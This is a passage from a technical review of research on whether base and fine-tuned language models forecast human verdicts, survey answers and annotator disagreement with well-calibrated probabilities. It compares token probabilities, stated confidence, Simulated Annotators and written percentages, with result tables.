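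Llama is the exception, because its instruction-tuned version was better calibrated than its base version in four of the five tasks. The results do not clearly explain why. In those tasks, the models saw a person's earlier answers. In a related test, they saw no earlier answers and had to match the share of people who gave each answer. On all six datasets of human responses, the tuned version of every model, including Llama, was further from the human shares than the base version.

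Spectrum Tuning, Sorensen and colleagues' proposed method, is a different kind of fine-tuning that keeps the incentive of base training. They collected more than 90 tasks with many possible answers from over 40 sources, such as survey responses, people's preferences and random draws from a known distribution. Each training example has a task description followed by a series of answers in random order. The log loss covers the answers but not the description or the questions. When the model has seen only the description, it does best by giving each answer a probability that matches how often it occurs. As it sees more answers from the same person, it does best by shifting probability towards the answers that person tends to give.

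The Spectrum models had the lowest ECE of the three versions in 9 of 15 cases, on tasks from sources not used in training. They started from the base model's weights, so this shows mainly that fine-tuning can preserve or improve calibration. A further experiment applied Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-tuned models. It reduced their log loss on the multiple-choice tasks from 2.62 to 1.08, compared with 1.19 for the base models. These figures are averages across models and tasks, scaled so that the standard Spectrum model scores 1. Training on about 39,000 sequences thus reversed most of the harm from instruction tuning. Spectrum models generally do worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests with one correct answer, so a company would probably run one as a separate forecaster alongside its chatbot.

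### Where fine-tuned models predict people better

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares how well 120 pairs of base and fine-tuned models predict 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, for example, players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and the model predicts whether a person will accept the current offer. The forecast is the token probability of "accept" relative to "reject". Each model's score is the correlation between its forecasts and what people did.

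In Shapira and colleagues' study, the base model predicted people better than its fine-tuned version in 213 of 235 comparisons. These exclude pairs that gave too little probability to the allowed answers, or in which neither model predicted people even moderately well. The base model's advantage grew with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation rose from 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. The comparisons are not fully independent, since 97 of them involve Qwen models, but the base model did better in most comparisons in each of the seven largest model families.

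The result reversed when the players had no history with each other. Fine-tuned models won 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games and 62 of 90 on choices between two lotteries. The same reversal appeared within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, fine-tuned models won 61 comparisons and lost 32, but from the second round on they won 4 and lost 82.

Shapira and colleagues propose that fine-tuning pulls predictions towards what people approve of or what theory recommends. In the one-shot games, fine-tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. People's choices in those games also followed the equilibrium fairly well, with a correlation of 0.62. Once players have a history, they retaliate, bluff and hold grudges, so the recommended behaviour predicts their choices poorly. The pull towards recommended behaviour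 would also explain the changed top choices that Binz and colleagues found. The difference between the two settings counts against the idea that fine-tuning just makes models forget, since forgetting should hurt predictions everywhere.

However, a model's predictions can correlate perfectly with the true shares and still be poorly calibrated, as they would be if the model always gave half the correct probability. This may be why Binz and colleagues found that fine-tuning made predictions worse in every domain they examined, including risky choices, while Shapira and colleagues found that it helped for lotteries. A fine-tuned model could be better at telling which lotteries people like and still have a worse log loss because its probabilities are too extreme. Many of the Psych-201 transcripts also contain a long run of earlier responses, the condition that favoured base models in the games.

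A reviewer's verdict on a single draft is probably more like the one-shot games than like round eight of a negotiation. If so, a fine-tuned model might well rank drafts better than its base version but need more correction to its probabilities. Nobody has established this for reviews, and the tuned Qwen model's lower accuracy on chatbot preferences is a reason not to assume it.

### Could the prompt format be the cause?

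Fine-tuned models, unlike base models, are trained to rely on a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns in a conversation. A comparison could therefore reflect how well each model handles its prompt rather than how fine-tuning changed its forecasts.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether prompt format explained the base models' advantage by running both versions of each model on identical prompts. With plain text for both, the base model won five times as often as the fine-tuned one. With the chat template for both, it won 5.3 times as often, even though the format was new to it. Both ratios are below the original 9.7 to 1, so matching the formats narrowed the difference but did not remove it. The researchers also varied the wording, partly because a model may output its own answer instead of a forecast. When they explicitly asked for a prediction of what a human would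 do, base models won 105 comparisons and lost 3.

The other two studies took similar precautions. Binz and colleagues left the template out of their main results because it made the fine-tuned models' predictions worse, most of all for Qwen3. Sorensen and colleagues tested each instruction-tuned model with the base model's prompt and two chat-style prompts, then used its best result. The prompt format affects the size of the gap but does not explain why the gap exists.

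*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) examines whether instruction-tuned models are miscalibrated in general or only when they follow the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer presented by the user, and they attribute part of the miscalibration to the conversational format. A support desk that asks the same model to predict a verdict and then rate its confidence could try presenting the prediction as somebody else's, though this would need to be tested on predicted human verdicts.

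Base models can put much of their probability on invalid answers, depending on the prompt. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with the opening of a structured answer, so that the next token had to be the decision. When they replaced this ending with ordinary wording, the probability that base models gave to valid decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%. Sorensen and colleagues found that base models put only about half their probability on valid answers when given a description but no examples. Both studies rescale the probabilities of the valid options to sum to one, so their headline results don't show this weakness. Rescaling is reasonable for research, but anyone deploying a base model has to build the prompt with care.

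### Which stage of training does the damage?

Developers usually produce an instruction-tuned model in several stages, each using different data. They first use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then preference fine-tuning, often with further reinforcement learning on maths and programming. The studies of human choices mostly compare the base model with the finished model, so they can't show which stage caused the harm. Binz and colleagues' slightly larger effect for reasoning models doesn't show this either, because those models differ from instruction-tuned ones in both data and training method.

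Researchers have compared versions of the same model on questions that have right answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested a Mistral-7B base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version further trained with DPO. The first two were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, since base training and supervised fine-tuning use log loss and DPO does not.

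Leng and colleagues found a similar loss of calibration in the confidence that models state. They asked models to answer commonsense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before preference fine-tuning and clustered near the top afterwards. In a wider test on six datasets, reinforcement learning with PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF, generally improved accuracy but raised ECE and lowered AUROC.

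They suspected the reward models' preference for high confidence scores, described earlier, and tested the idea by changing the reward. One method, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on copies of an answer with high and low confidence scores, so that it favours the high score on answers people preferred and the low score on answers they rejected. The other, PPO-C, removes the confidence score before the reward model sees the answer and then adjusts the reward:

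adjusted reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* − average reward) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here *r* is the reward for the answer alone, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above the running average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward. If it scores one point below, the same confidence subtracts 0.8. Both methods gave lower ECE than ordinary PPO. With PPO-M, a Llama model's ECE on school maths problems fell by 6.4 percentage points while its accuracy rose by 2.7. Leng and colleagues also ran PPO with the same requests for confidence but with the original reward model, and this gave worse calibration than either method. This is good evidence that the reward itself causes part of the overconfidence, at least when models state their confidence on questions with right answers.

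*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one reward model, from the OpenAssistant project, scored plain statements higher than either hedged or emphatic ones. Hedged wording got −1.9 on average and emphatic wording 0.8, while a plain statement with no marker of certainty got 4.0. A model trained on that reward would learn to drop its hedges, but not necessarily to add emphatic wording.

Fine-tuning with a suitable objective can also improve predictions of people. Centaur was fine-tuned on the transcripts of an earlier, smaller version of Psych-201. Binz and colleagues found that this improved its predictions of people on tasks outside its training set by an average of 0.28 in Cohen's *d*, a larger change than any of the average losses they report for ordinary post-training. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) has a similar result for target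 probability distributions that do not come from human verdicts. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B cut the distance between its sampled answers and the target from 0.32 to between 0.12 and 0.14, whereas the best temperature tried on the untuned model gave 0.25. In *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), a study of models that answer questions about images, calibration after fine-tuning improved on more datasets than it worsened on.

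The results suggest that the training objective and the data affect calibration, and that preference training is the most likely cause of miscalibration. Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model overconfident. If every example answer to a contested question takes the same side, log loss trains the model to be certain about a question that divides people. To separate the effects of the stages, researchers would have to score the same model after each one on the same human verdicts. The Olmo models would be a good first choice because their training is fully open and reproducible.

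## Token probabilities and stated confidence compared on single verdicts

Most organisations can't retrain the models they use, but they can choose which confidence number to read from a trained chat model. The two easiest to obtain are the token probability of the predicted verdict and the confidence the model writes when asked for it. In 2023 researchers found that the written number was often better calibrated on factual questions. This did not hold in a later test on human preferences, and part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure each number.

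### How to obtain each number

To measure a verdict's token probability, one gives the model the case and ends the prompt where the verdict should come, for example after "Verdict:". Several tokens can express the same verdict, such as "approve" with and without a leading space, so one adds their probabilities. Suppose the two forms of "approve" get 62% and 6%, "reject" gets 2%, and the remaining 30% goes to tokens that begin some other reply, such as "The". The probability of "approve" is then 68%, or about 97% (0.68 ÷ 0.70) if one counts only the valid verdicts.

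For answers of several tokens, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that long answers don't score low merely because they are long. It also tests the probability of the first token alone.

To get a stated confidence, researchers can ask a model for its verdict and a probability in one reply, or ask for the probability in a second message. Tian and colleagues tried both. They also let models choose a phrase such as "likely", which they converted to a number using a survey of 123 people. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed each model the question, the options and its own earlier answer, and had it choose one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". When a model states a number, it is also choosing among tokens. It may have given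 "90" a probability of 60% and "80" a probability of 30%, but the user sees only "90".

### What a chain of reasoning does to the token probability

Many current models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. The token probability that one reads afterwards is conditional on that text. If the reasoning has concluded that a reply is too blunt, "reject" is almost certain to come next, however easily the reasoning could have gone the other way. The overall probability of verdict A is an average over all the chains of reasoning that the model could have written, weighted by how likely each one is:

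P(A) = Σ P(chain) × P(A given the chain)

Suppose seven of ten runs on the same case end in verdict A and three end in verdict B, each with a token probability of 99% for its own verdict. The estimated overall probability of A is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 70%. A single run would show 99% for A or 99% for B, with no sign that another run might reverse the verdict.

In this example, counting the votes gives almost the same figure as averaging the token probabilities. The two methods diverge when the verdicts have lower token probabilities. If each verdict had a token probability of only 60%, the average for A would be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%, while A's share of the votes would still be 70%.

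*Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes a calibration method for judge models that reason. It uses the full pattern of votes across repeated runs, because a majority vote treats a narrow split the same as a strong consensus.

### The 2023 result on factual questions

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on trivia, science exam questions, and questions about common misconceptions, and scored them against the correct answers. GPT-4's stated confidence had a lower ECE than its sampled probability on all three: 0.024 against 0.078 on trivia, 0.201 against 0.219 on science, and 0.350 against 0.445 on misconceptions. Having GPT-4 list four guesses with a probability for each lowered the ECE of its stated confidence on the two harder sets, to 0.056 on science and 0.198 on misconceptions, but asking for reasoning first did not help.

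The sampled probability in this comparison measures agreement across ten runs and is not a token probability. Tian and colleagues used it because many companies did not offer access to token probabilities.

For Claude 1, stated confidence had a higher ECE than sampling on two of the three datasets, and it was worse on all three at identifying the answers most likely to be right. For Llama-2, stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling on all three datasets but was worse at identifying those answers on two. Listing several guesses helps less when the only possible verdicts are "approve" and "reject", since the second guess can only be the other option.

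Kumaran and colleagues later compared stated confidence with true token probabilities on factual multiple-choice questions, using GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models. Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for token probability. The two measures therefore carry different information about what the model will do, though combining them wouldn't necessarily predict correctness any better.

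### The comparison on human preferences

Jung and colleagues compared token probability with stated confidence in three judge models, scoring the models against the human majority's choice in each pair of texts. The pairs were chat assistants' answers from AlpacaEval and summaries of online posts from TL;DR. They left out ties. They read the token probability directly and asked for stated confidence using the method Tian and colleagues had proposed. The table gives ECE first and AUROC second.

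| Judge and confidence measure | AlpacaEval | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, token probability | 0.217 / 0.642 | 0.196 / 0.731 |
| GPT-4-turbo, stated confidence | 0.215 / 0.550 | 0.194 / 0.548 |
| GPT-4-turbo, Simulated Annotators | 0.095 / 0.723 | 0.039 / 0.755 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, token probability | 0.293 / 0.581 | 0.228 / 0.653 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, stated confidence | 0.306 / 0.505 | 0.211 / 0.607 |
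| GPT-3.5-turbo, Simulated Annotators | 0.058 / 0.632 | 0.043 / 0.704 |
| Mistral-7B, token probability | 0.374 / 0.457 | 0.306 / 0.613 |
| Mistral-7B, stated confidence | 0.414 / 0.490 | 0.335 / 0.578 |
| Mistral-7B, Simulated Annotators | 0.075 / 0.632 | 0.103 / 0.654 |

Token probability and stated confidence each had the lower ECE in three of the six comparisons, and both were badly overconfident. GPT-4-turbo matched the majority on 72.4% of the AlpacaEval pairs. If all of its calibration error was overconfidence, its average token probability was about 94%. The same calculation gives Mistral-7B an average of 99%, although it was right only 62% of the time.

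The token probability had the higher AUROC in five of the six comparisons. The exception was Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval, where both the token probability and the stated confidence were worse than chance. GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence was barely above chance on AlpacaEval, as it was on the summaries. Its token probability was clearly more useful, though an AUROC of 0.642 is still weak.

Mistral-7B's stated confidence must also have been too low in some groups of cases. Its reported ECE is 0.414, but a model that is right 61.8% of the time can reach at most 0.382 through overconfidence alone, by always claiming 100%. Lowering all its stated confidence values would therefore worsen calibration in the underconfident groups.

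These models would probably look even more overconfident if they were compared with a single reviewer's verdicts, since judges usually agree with a majority more often than with an individual.

The result doesn't quite contradict the one from 2023, because Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with sampled agreement, while Jung and colleagues compared it with the token probability. The tasks also differ, since the strength of a judge's own preference is not quite a forecast of human agreement. But the newer result does show that a confidence measure that worked on trivia won't necessarily work on preferences.

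### Simulated Annotators

The third row for each judge shows a method that Jung and colleagues call Simulated Annotators. They build several prompts, each with examples of one annotator's past verdicts followed by the new pair. The instruction asks the model to "predict the annotator's verdict". They then read the token probability of each verdict in every prompt and average across the prompts:

confidence = the larger of the average P(A) and the average P(B)

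The results in the table use five annotators with five examples each. Suppose the five prompts give verdict A probabilities of 99%, 98%, 97%, 95% and 20%. The average is about 82%, so the predicted verdict is A with 82% confidence. The fifth prompt lowers the confidence, just as the three chains that reached a different verdict did in the earlier example.

GPT-4-turbo's ECE fell from 0.217 to 0.095 on AlpacaEval and from 0.196 to 0.039 on TL;DR. The weaker judges, GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral-7B, improved even more. On AlpacaEval, both ended up better calibrated than GPT-4-turbo, though still worse at ranking their verdicts. They also became more accurate. On AlpacaEval, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 69.4% and Mistral-7B's from 61.8% to 68.4%.

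Most of the calibration gain from the examples does not seem to come from teaching the model how different people judge. Jung and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo the same example pairs but replaced each annotator's verdict with a coin flip. ECE still fell to 0.113 on AlpacaEval and 0.079 on TL;DR, which is about 85% of the original gain on one dataset and 75% on the other.

Most of the gain must therefore come from something other than knowledge of real verdicts. It could come from averaging over five different prompts, which moderates extreme probabilities whenever the prompts disagree. It could also come from the instruction, which asks for somebody else's verdict. The plain token probability came from a prompt without examples, so that prompt's wording can't have been quite the same. The experiment does not separate these explanations. A team could do so with little extra work by asking for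 a forecast of a reviewer's verdict without any examples, and then averaging over several rewordings of that request.

Real labels seem to matter more for ranking. On TL;DR, they raised AUROC from 0.731 to 0.755, while random labels raised it only to 0.734. On AlpacaEval, however, random labels raised AUROC from 0.642 to 0.705, most of the way to the 0.723 reached with real labels. Jung and colleagues report the random-label control only for GPT-4-turbo, so it is unclear how much the weaker judges depended on real labels.

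Labelling the examples with the majority's verdict, and using different example pairs in each prompt, gave an ECE of 0.106 on AlpacaEval and 0.062 on TL;DR. The AUROC was almost the same as with individual verdicts. A support desk with one recorded decision per draft could therefore use this version.

Averaging over chains of reasoning helped much less. Jung and colleagues had Mistral-7B write 20 chains for each pair and averaged the resulting token probabilities. ECE fell from 0.374 to 0.292 on AlpacaEval and from 0.306 to 0.275 on TL;DR. It was still several times as high as with Simulated Annotators on AlpacaEval, and more than twice as high on TL;DR. If a model's chains nearly all reach the same verdict, averaging them leaves the confidence high, whether or not people agree.

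They also tried methods that measure uncertainty by how much the text of the chains varies. The best of these, semantic entropy, groups chains that mean the same thing and measures how widely the model's probability spreads over the groups. Its AUROC was close to that of Simulated Annotators on TL;DR (0.650 against 0.654) but lower on AlpacaEval (0.572 against 0.632). It also requires 20 written chains and a second model to compare their meanings, whereas Simulated Annotators requires five short forecasts.

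### Using the whole distribution over scores

Judge models often rate one text at a time instead of choosing between two. Most systems keep only the score that the model writes and lose the probabilities it gave to the other scores. Suppose a judge rates two replies from 1 to 5 with these probabilities:

| | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Top score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt reply | 40% | 55% | 5% | 4 | 3.65 |
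| Friendly reply | 5% | 55% | 40% | 4 | 4.35 |

The top scores are tied, but the means clearly favour the friendly reply. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this idea on two sets of preference data, RewardBench and MT-Bench. The mean did better than the top score in 92 of 120 cases. (Some RewardBench pairs contain an answer with an outright error, so its labels are partly a matter of correctness.)

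In the example, the friendly reply's mean score is 0.7 higher. One way to convert the scores into a probability that people will prefer it is to treat the two scores as independent draws. The friendly reply then gets the higher score 60% of the time and ties 34% of the time, which gives it a 77% chance of winning if ties are split evenly. That figure would still need checking against human verdicts, because the spread of a judge's scores may not match the spread of opinion among people.

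Wang and colleagues also had the judge reason before giving a score. This narrowed the distribution over scores, as one would expect if each chain of reasoning settles the score before the model writes it. Taking the mean then adds little, because nearly all the probability is on one number. Reasoning often helped, though, when the judge ranked two answers. They measured calibration by mean squared error, which, like the Brier score, also rewards accuracy, so their figures can't be compared with the ECE values above. A desk that wants both the benefit of reasoning and a usable probability would probably do best to run the judge several times and average the distributions.

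Token probabilities can also refine stated confidence. Models tend to write the same few round numbers, which leaves many cases tied. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, average the numbers a model could have written, weighted by their token probabilities. If "90" has a probability of 60%, "80" has 30% and "70" has 10%, the confidence becomes 85%. On classification tasks, this method scored 2.3 points higher than plain stated confidence on a measure of average accuracy as the least confident cases are removed. It doesn't make the model more expensive to run, but it requires access to token probabilities.

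### How the measurement can decide the winner

Kim and Kang show that the result of such a comparison can depend on where the token probability is measured. They tested five open models on four sets of factual questions (20 combinations) and scored everything against correct answers. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence in one reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, stated confidence and correctness label fixed, and measured the token probability of that answer after different prompts. The average AUROC of stated confidence was therefore 0.702 for every prompt.

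| What the prompt asks | Text just before the answer | AUROC of token probability | Lead of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, followed by "Answer:" | None, the answer opens the reply | 0.568 | +0.134 |
| The question alone | "Answer:" | 0.549 | +0.153 |
| A short guess | "Answer:" | 0.721 | −0.019 |
| A guess and its probability | "Guess:" | 0.757 | −0.055 |

Stated confidence appears better than token probability at finding errors with the first prompt, but worse with the last prompt, which produced the answers. Between these two prompts, the measure with the higher AUROC changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. The AUROC of the token probability jumps only when the prompt starts asking for a short guess, so the instruction matters far more than the position of the word "Answer:".

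ECE was just as unstable. The average token probability of the same answers rose from 15% after the first prompt to 73% after the last. It was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the first prompt and above it in all 20 after the last, so which prompt gave better calibration depended on the model's accuracy. A confidence threshold chosen with one prompt may not work with another. The effect appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters and was weaker in base models.

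These were mostly free-text answers, though, and predicted verdicts are usually a single word or letter. When Kim and Kang had models choose from lettered options, changing the prompt moved the AUROC gap by only 0.043 on average and never changed which method had the higher AUROC. The ECE gap still moved considerably for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Jung and colleagues' judges answered "A" or "B", so the AUROC result is some reason to trust their finding that token probabilities rank verdicts better than stated confidence does. Their ECE values may depend more on the prompt's wording. The evidence is indirect, because Kim and Kang tested neither human preferences nor models that reason before answering.

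Stated confidence also has weaknesses when a model rates an answer that someone has supplied. In Kim and Kang's tests, models gave correct answers only 5.6 points more confidence on average than plausible wrong ones, and in 22% of pairs they gave the correct answer less. When a model had answered wrongly, it rated its own answer 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question. A desk that has one model predict verdicts and another rate those predictions should therefore calibrate the second model on its ratings of another model's predictions.

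Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) also report, more generally, that confidence methods that do well on calibration or error detection often give different numbers when the prompt changes slightly, or nearly the same number when the answer's meaning changes.

### Stated confidence in newer models

GPT-4-turbo and the other judges in the preference comparison are now old models. Tests of newer models on factual questions show large differences in stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, but it does not measure token probabilities.

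Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing among the four options and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than stating 50% for every answer. Within the GPT-5 family, raising the reasoning effort from low to standard improved the score from 0.141 to 0.117, but raising it to high gave 0.121.

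A Brier score also falls as accuracy rises, so a model can get a low one without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, and stating 82.7% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.143. It scored 0.103, so its confidence carried information about individual questions. The one human tester, who had a minute per question and internet access, was right only 70.5% of the time but scored 0.105. A constant confidence of 70.5% would have scored 0.208, so the human was much better than Gemini at knowing which answers to doubt.

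Some of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models tended to state 25% confidence on these, although they were right more often than that. They seem to use 25% to mean "I don't know", even when they have some information. If they did the same with a two-way verdict, a stated 50% could hide a useful lean towards approval or rejection that the token probability might still show.

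*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a closer parallel to predicting a reviewer. It tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, mostly on questions with right answers. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

One of the tests, LifeEval, gave a model a person's sex and minimum age. The model had to guess the person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Michael and colleagues scored the stated probabilities against the population's death rates, which determine the correct probability for every guess even though nobody can know when one unnamed person will die. Predicting which side of a 6-to-4 split a randomly chosen reviewer will take involves the same kind of uncertainty.

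Reasoning models were well calibrated on this test. Their stated confidence averaged 53.5% and their accuracy was 54.2%, with an ECE of 0.037. For ordinary chat models, stated confidence averaged 66.5% and accuracy was 52.8%, with an ECE of 0.150. All the models were instructed to reason step by step, so the difference must come from something other than whether they reasoned at all, such as their training or size. Across both groups, guesses that had to be within one year were the hardest, with an average stated confidence of 34.2% and an accuracy of 9.6%.

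LifeEval shows that some models can state sensible probabilities for an outcome that is random given the information they have. But governments publish tables of death rates, which may well have been in the models' training data. No such table exists for a support desk's reviewers, so a model would first have to estimate what share of them would give each verdict.

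## Surveys: predicting how a population's verdicts divide

Some survey researchers now ask language models to forecast what share of a population will choose each answer to a question, rather than what one person will decide. They hope to use these forecasts to test questionnaires before paying people to fill them in, or to give simulated societies plausible opinions. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so the researchers score a forecast by how far it is from the actual shares.

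The usual measure is total variation distance, which Baan and colleagues call DistCE. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and forecast shares.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) gives an example from an international survey that asked whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. The last column shows the distance from guessing 25% for every answer.

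| Country | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not a moral issue | Depends | Distance from flat guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 67% | 6% | 25% | 2% | 0.42 |
| Britain | 39% | 9% | 47% | 5% | 0.36 |
| Pakistan | 1% | 95% | 2% | 2% | 0.70 |

A model that used Japan's shares as its forecast for Britain would be off by 28, 3, 22 and 3 points. Half the sum of these errors is 28 points, so 28% of the forecast answers would have to move to another option to match Britain's.

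Total variation ignores the order of the options. Suppose a forecast overstates the share of people answering "very important" on a four-point scale by 20 percentage points. The total variation distance is 0.20 whether those people chose "rather important" or "not at all important". The Wasserstein distance also counts how far the misplaced answers have to move. Divided by the length of the scale, which is three steps, it is 0.07 if they chose "rather important" and 0.20 if they chose "not at all important".

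Whether a model's forecasts seem accurate can depend on how their distance from the human answers is measured. In security surveys, *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that the same forecasts looked close to the human experts' answers under Jensen-Shannon divergence but, for most models, far from them under a chi-square score. The models had put too much probability on options that few experts chose.

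### Three ways to express a distribution

Meister and colleagues compared three ways to get a model's prediction: reading its token probabilities, asking it to write percentages, and tallying the answer letters in a sequence of 30 simulated answers it writes.

The study used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, 100 questions on which countries disagree, and a new dataset in which 346 people said how likely they were to read various books. Each prompt named the group to simulate, such as Democrats or women. Some prompts also gave the real share of the group that chose each answer on five similar questions. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and real shares, so lower is better.

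| Model | Written percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

A guess that gave every option an equal share scored 0.363. Every model did better than this when it wrote out percentages. Raw token probabilities did worse for all three models that had them, largely because they were concentrated on one or two options. Temperature scaling fixed this for the two GPT models, though Meister and colleagues used the real shares to choose the temperature. It hardly helped Llama, so Llama's probabilities must have had some problem besides being too concentrated.

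They call the difference between writing percentages and writing simulated answers the knowledge-to-simulation gap, and define it as

gap = (distance of the sequence ÷ distance of the written percentages) − 1

For GPT-4 this is 0.278 ÷ 0.229 − 1, or 21%. The figure ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Claude Opus. Part of the gap comes from the method, since 30 answers can only approximate a distribution. Even 30 answers drawn from the real distribution would have scored 0.115.

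The human data have the same limitation. Only about 18 people per group rated each book, so even a forecaster who knew exactly how the wider group divides would typically be off by about 0.16 in predicting how those 18 people divide. The models' errors on books therefore look larger than they are.

Meister and colleagues also paid people to guess the shares for the American questions and the books. The people's average distance was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's written percentages. Outperforming people is a weak test, because people often misjudge what their political opponents think. In this study, people were not significantly better at guessing their own group's answers than other groups' answers.

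Naming a group can also produce a caricature. When the prompt described Democrats without giving any real answers, the models predicted on average that 13% of them would be "very unlikely" to read a given book, while the real figure was 33%. Adding the five examples of real shares greatly reduced this error.

### Simulated respondents

In many survey simulations, the researcher describes a person to the model, records the model's answer, repeats this for a hundred different descriptions and counts the results. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested this procedure with GPT-4o on 100 American survey questions. The simulated shares had a distance of 0.46 from the real shares, compared with 0.22 when the researchers asked the model once for the population's percentages.

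The simulated people's answers did not vary enough. When Jang and colleagues asked the same simulated person the same question 50 times, 57% of the person-question pairs gave an identical answer every time. Using descriptions of people who had taken the survey didn't help (the distance was 0.48). Shuffling the options and varying the wording between calls reduced the distance to 0.36, which is still much worse than asking for percentages.

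A simpler test shows how extreme the concentration can be. Told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 runs. On some targets of this kind, the log-odds between its top two answers exceeded 14. The log-odds of a 70-to-30 split are 0.85, so one would need a temperature of about 17 to get from one to the other, and the company's interface stops at 2. (Jang and colleagues also found that post-training makes this worse, in line with the comparisons of base and fine-tuned models.)

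Simulated answers were less accurate than the model's written percentages even on the 25 questions where the written percentages were worst. On those questions, the average distance was 0.49 for the simulated answers and 0.34 for the written percentages.

### Forecasting where annotators disagree

Ni and colleagues studied verdicts closer to those of the support desk. In their five datasets, annotators judged whether a post is hate speech, which of two chatbot answers is more helpful, and whether a post expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. They tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. For each dataset they drew 1,000 random cases and a separate set of 200 divided ones, in which at least two annotators disagreed with the majority and the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators.

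One of their two main metrics is variance correlation, the correlation across cases between the human variance and the variance implied by the model's forecast. The human variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of annotators who say yes. The metric measures whether the model can tell contested cases from clear ones. But suppose 40% of annotators say yes to one case and 50% to another. If the model forecasts 10% and 20%, the correlation is perfect even though both forecasts are 30 points too low. A forecast can also have exactly the right variance but the wrong majority, as when the model forecasts 80% and only 20% say yes.

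Distributional alignment, the average gap between the forecast and real shares, catches both errors. With only two options, it equals total variation distance. But it doesn't measure whether the forecasts rank cases correctly by how contested they are. Suppose the real shares in two cases are 33% and 40%. Forecasts of 40% and 33% have a smaller average gap (7 points) than forecasts of 15% and 40% (9 points), even though only the second pair ranks the more contested case higher.

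In 95% of 120 matched comparisons, written percentages did better on variance correlation than the share of yes answers in ten sampled runs. They also had the smaller gap in 92.5% of comparisons on random cases and 98% on divided cases. Sampling was usually better at identifying the majority's label, with written percentages doing better in only 28% of those comparisons.

The 95% figure probably overstates the advantage, because the sampling prompts asked for the most likely human label, not a proportion. On a case that split 6 to 4, a perfect forecaster would give the majority's label in all ten runs and so appear to have missed the disagreement completely. The tests by Meister's and Jang's teams are better evidence here, since their sampling prompts asked for simulated answers.

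Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary RLHF models with models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths, and trained the smaller models in the family to imitate its output. The R1 models had the smaller gap in only 18% of 50 comparisons on divided cases, but in 62% on random cases. Forcing them to reason for longer rarely made a significant difference.

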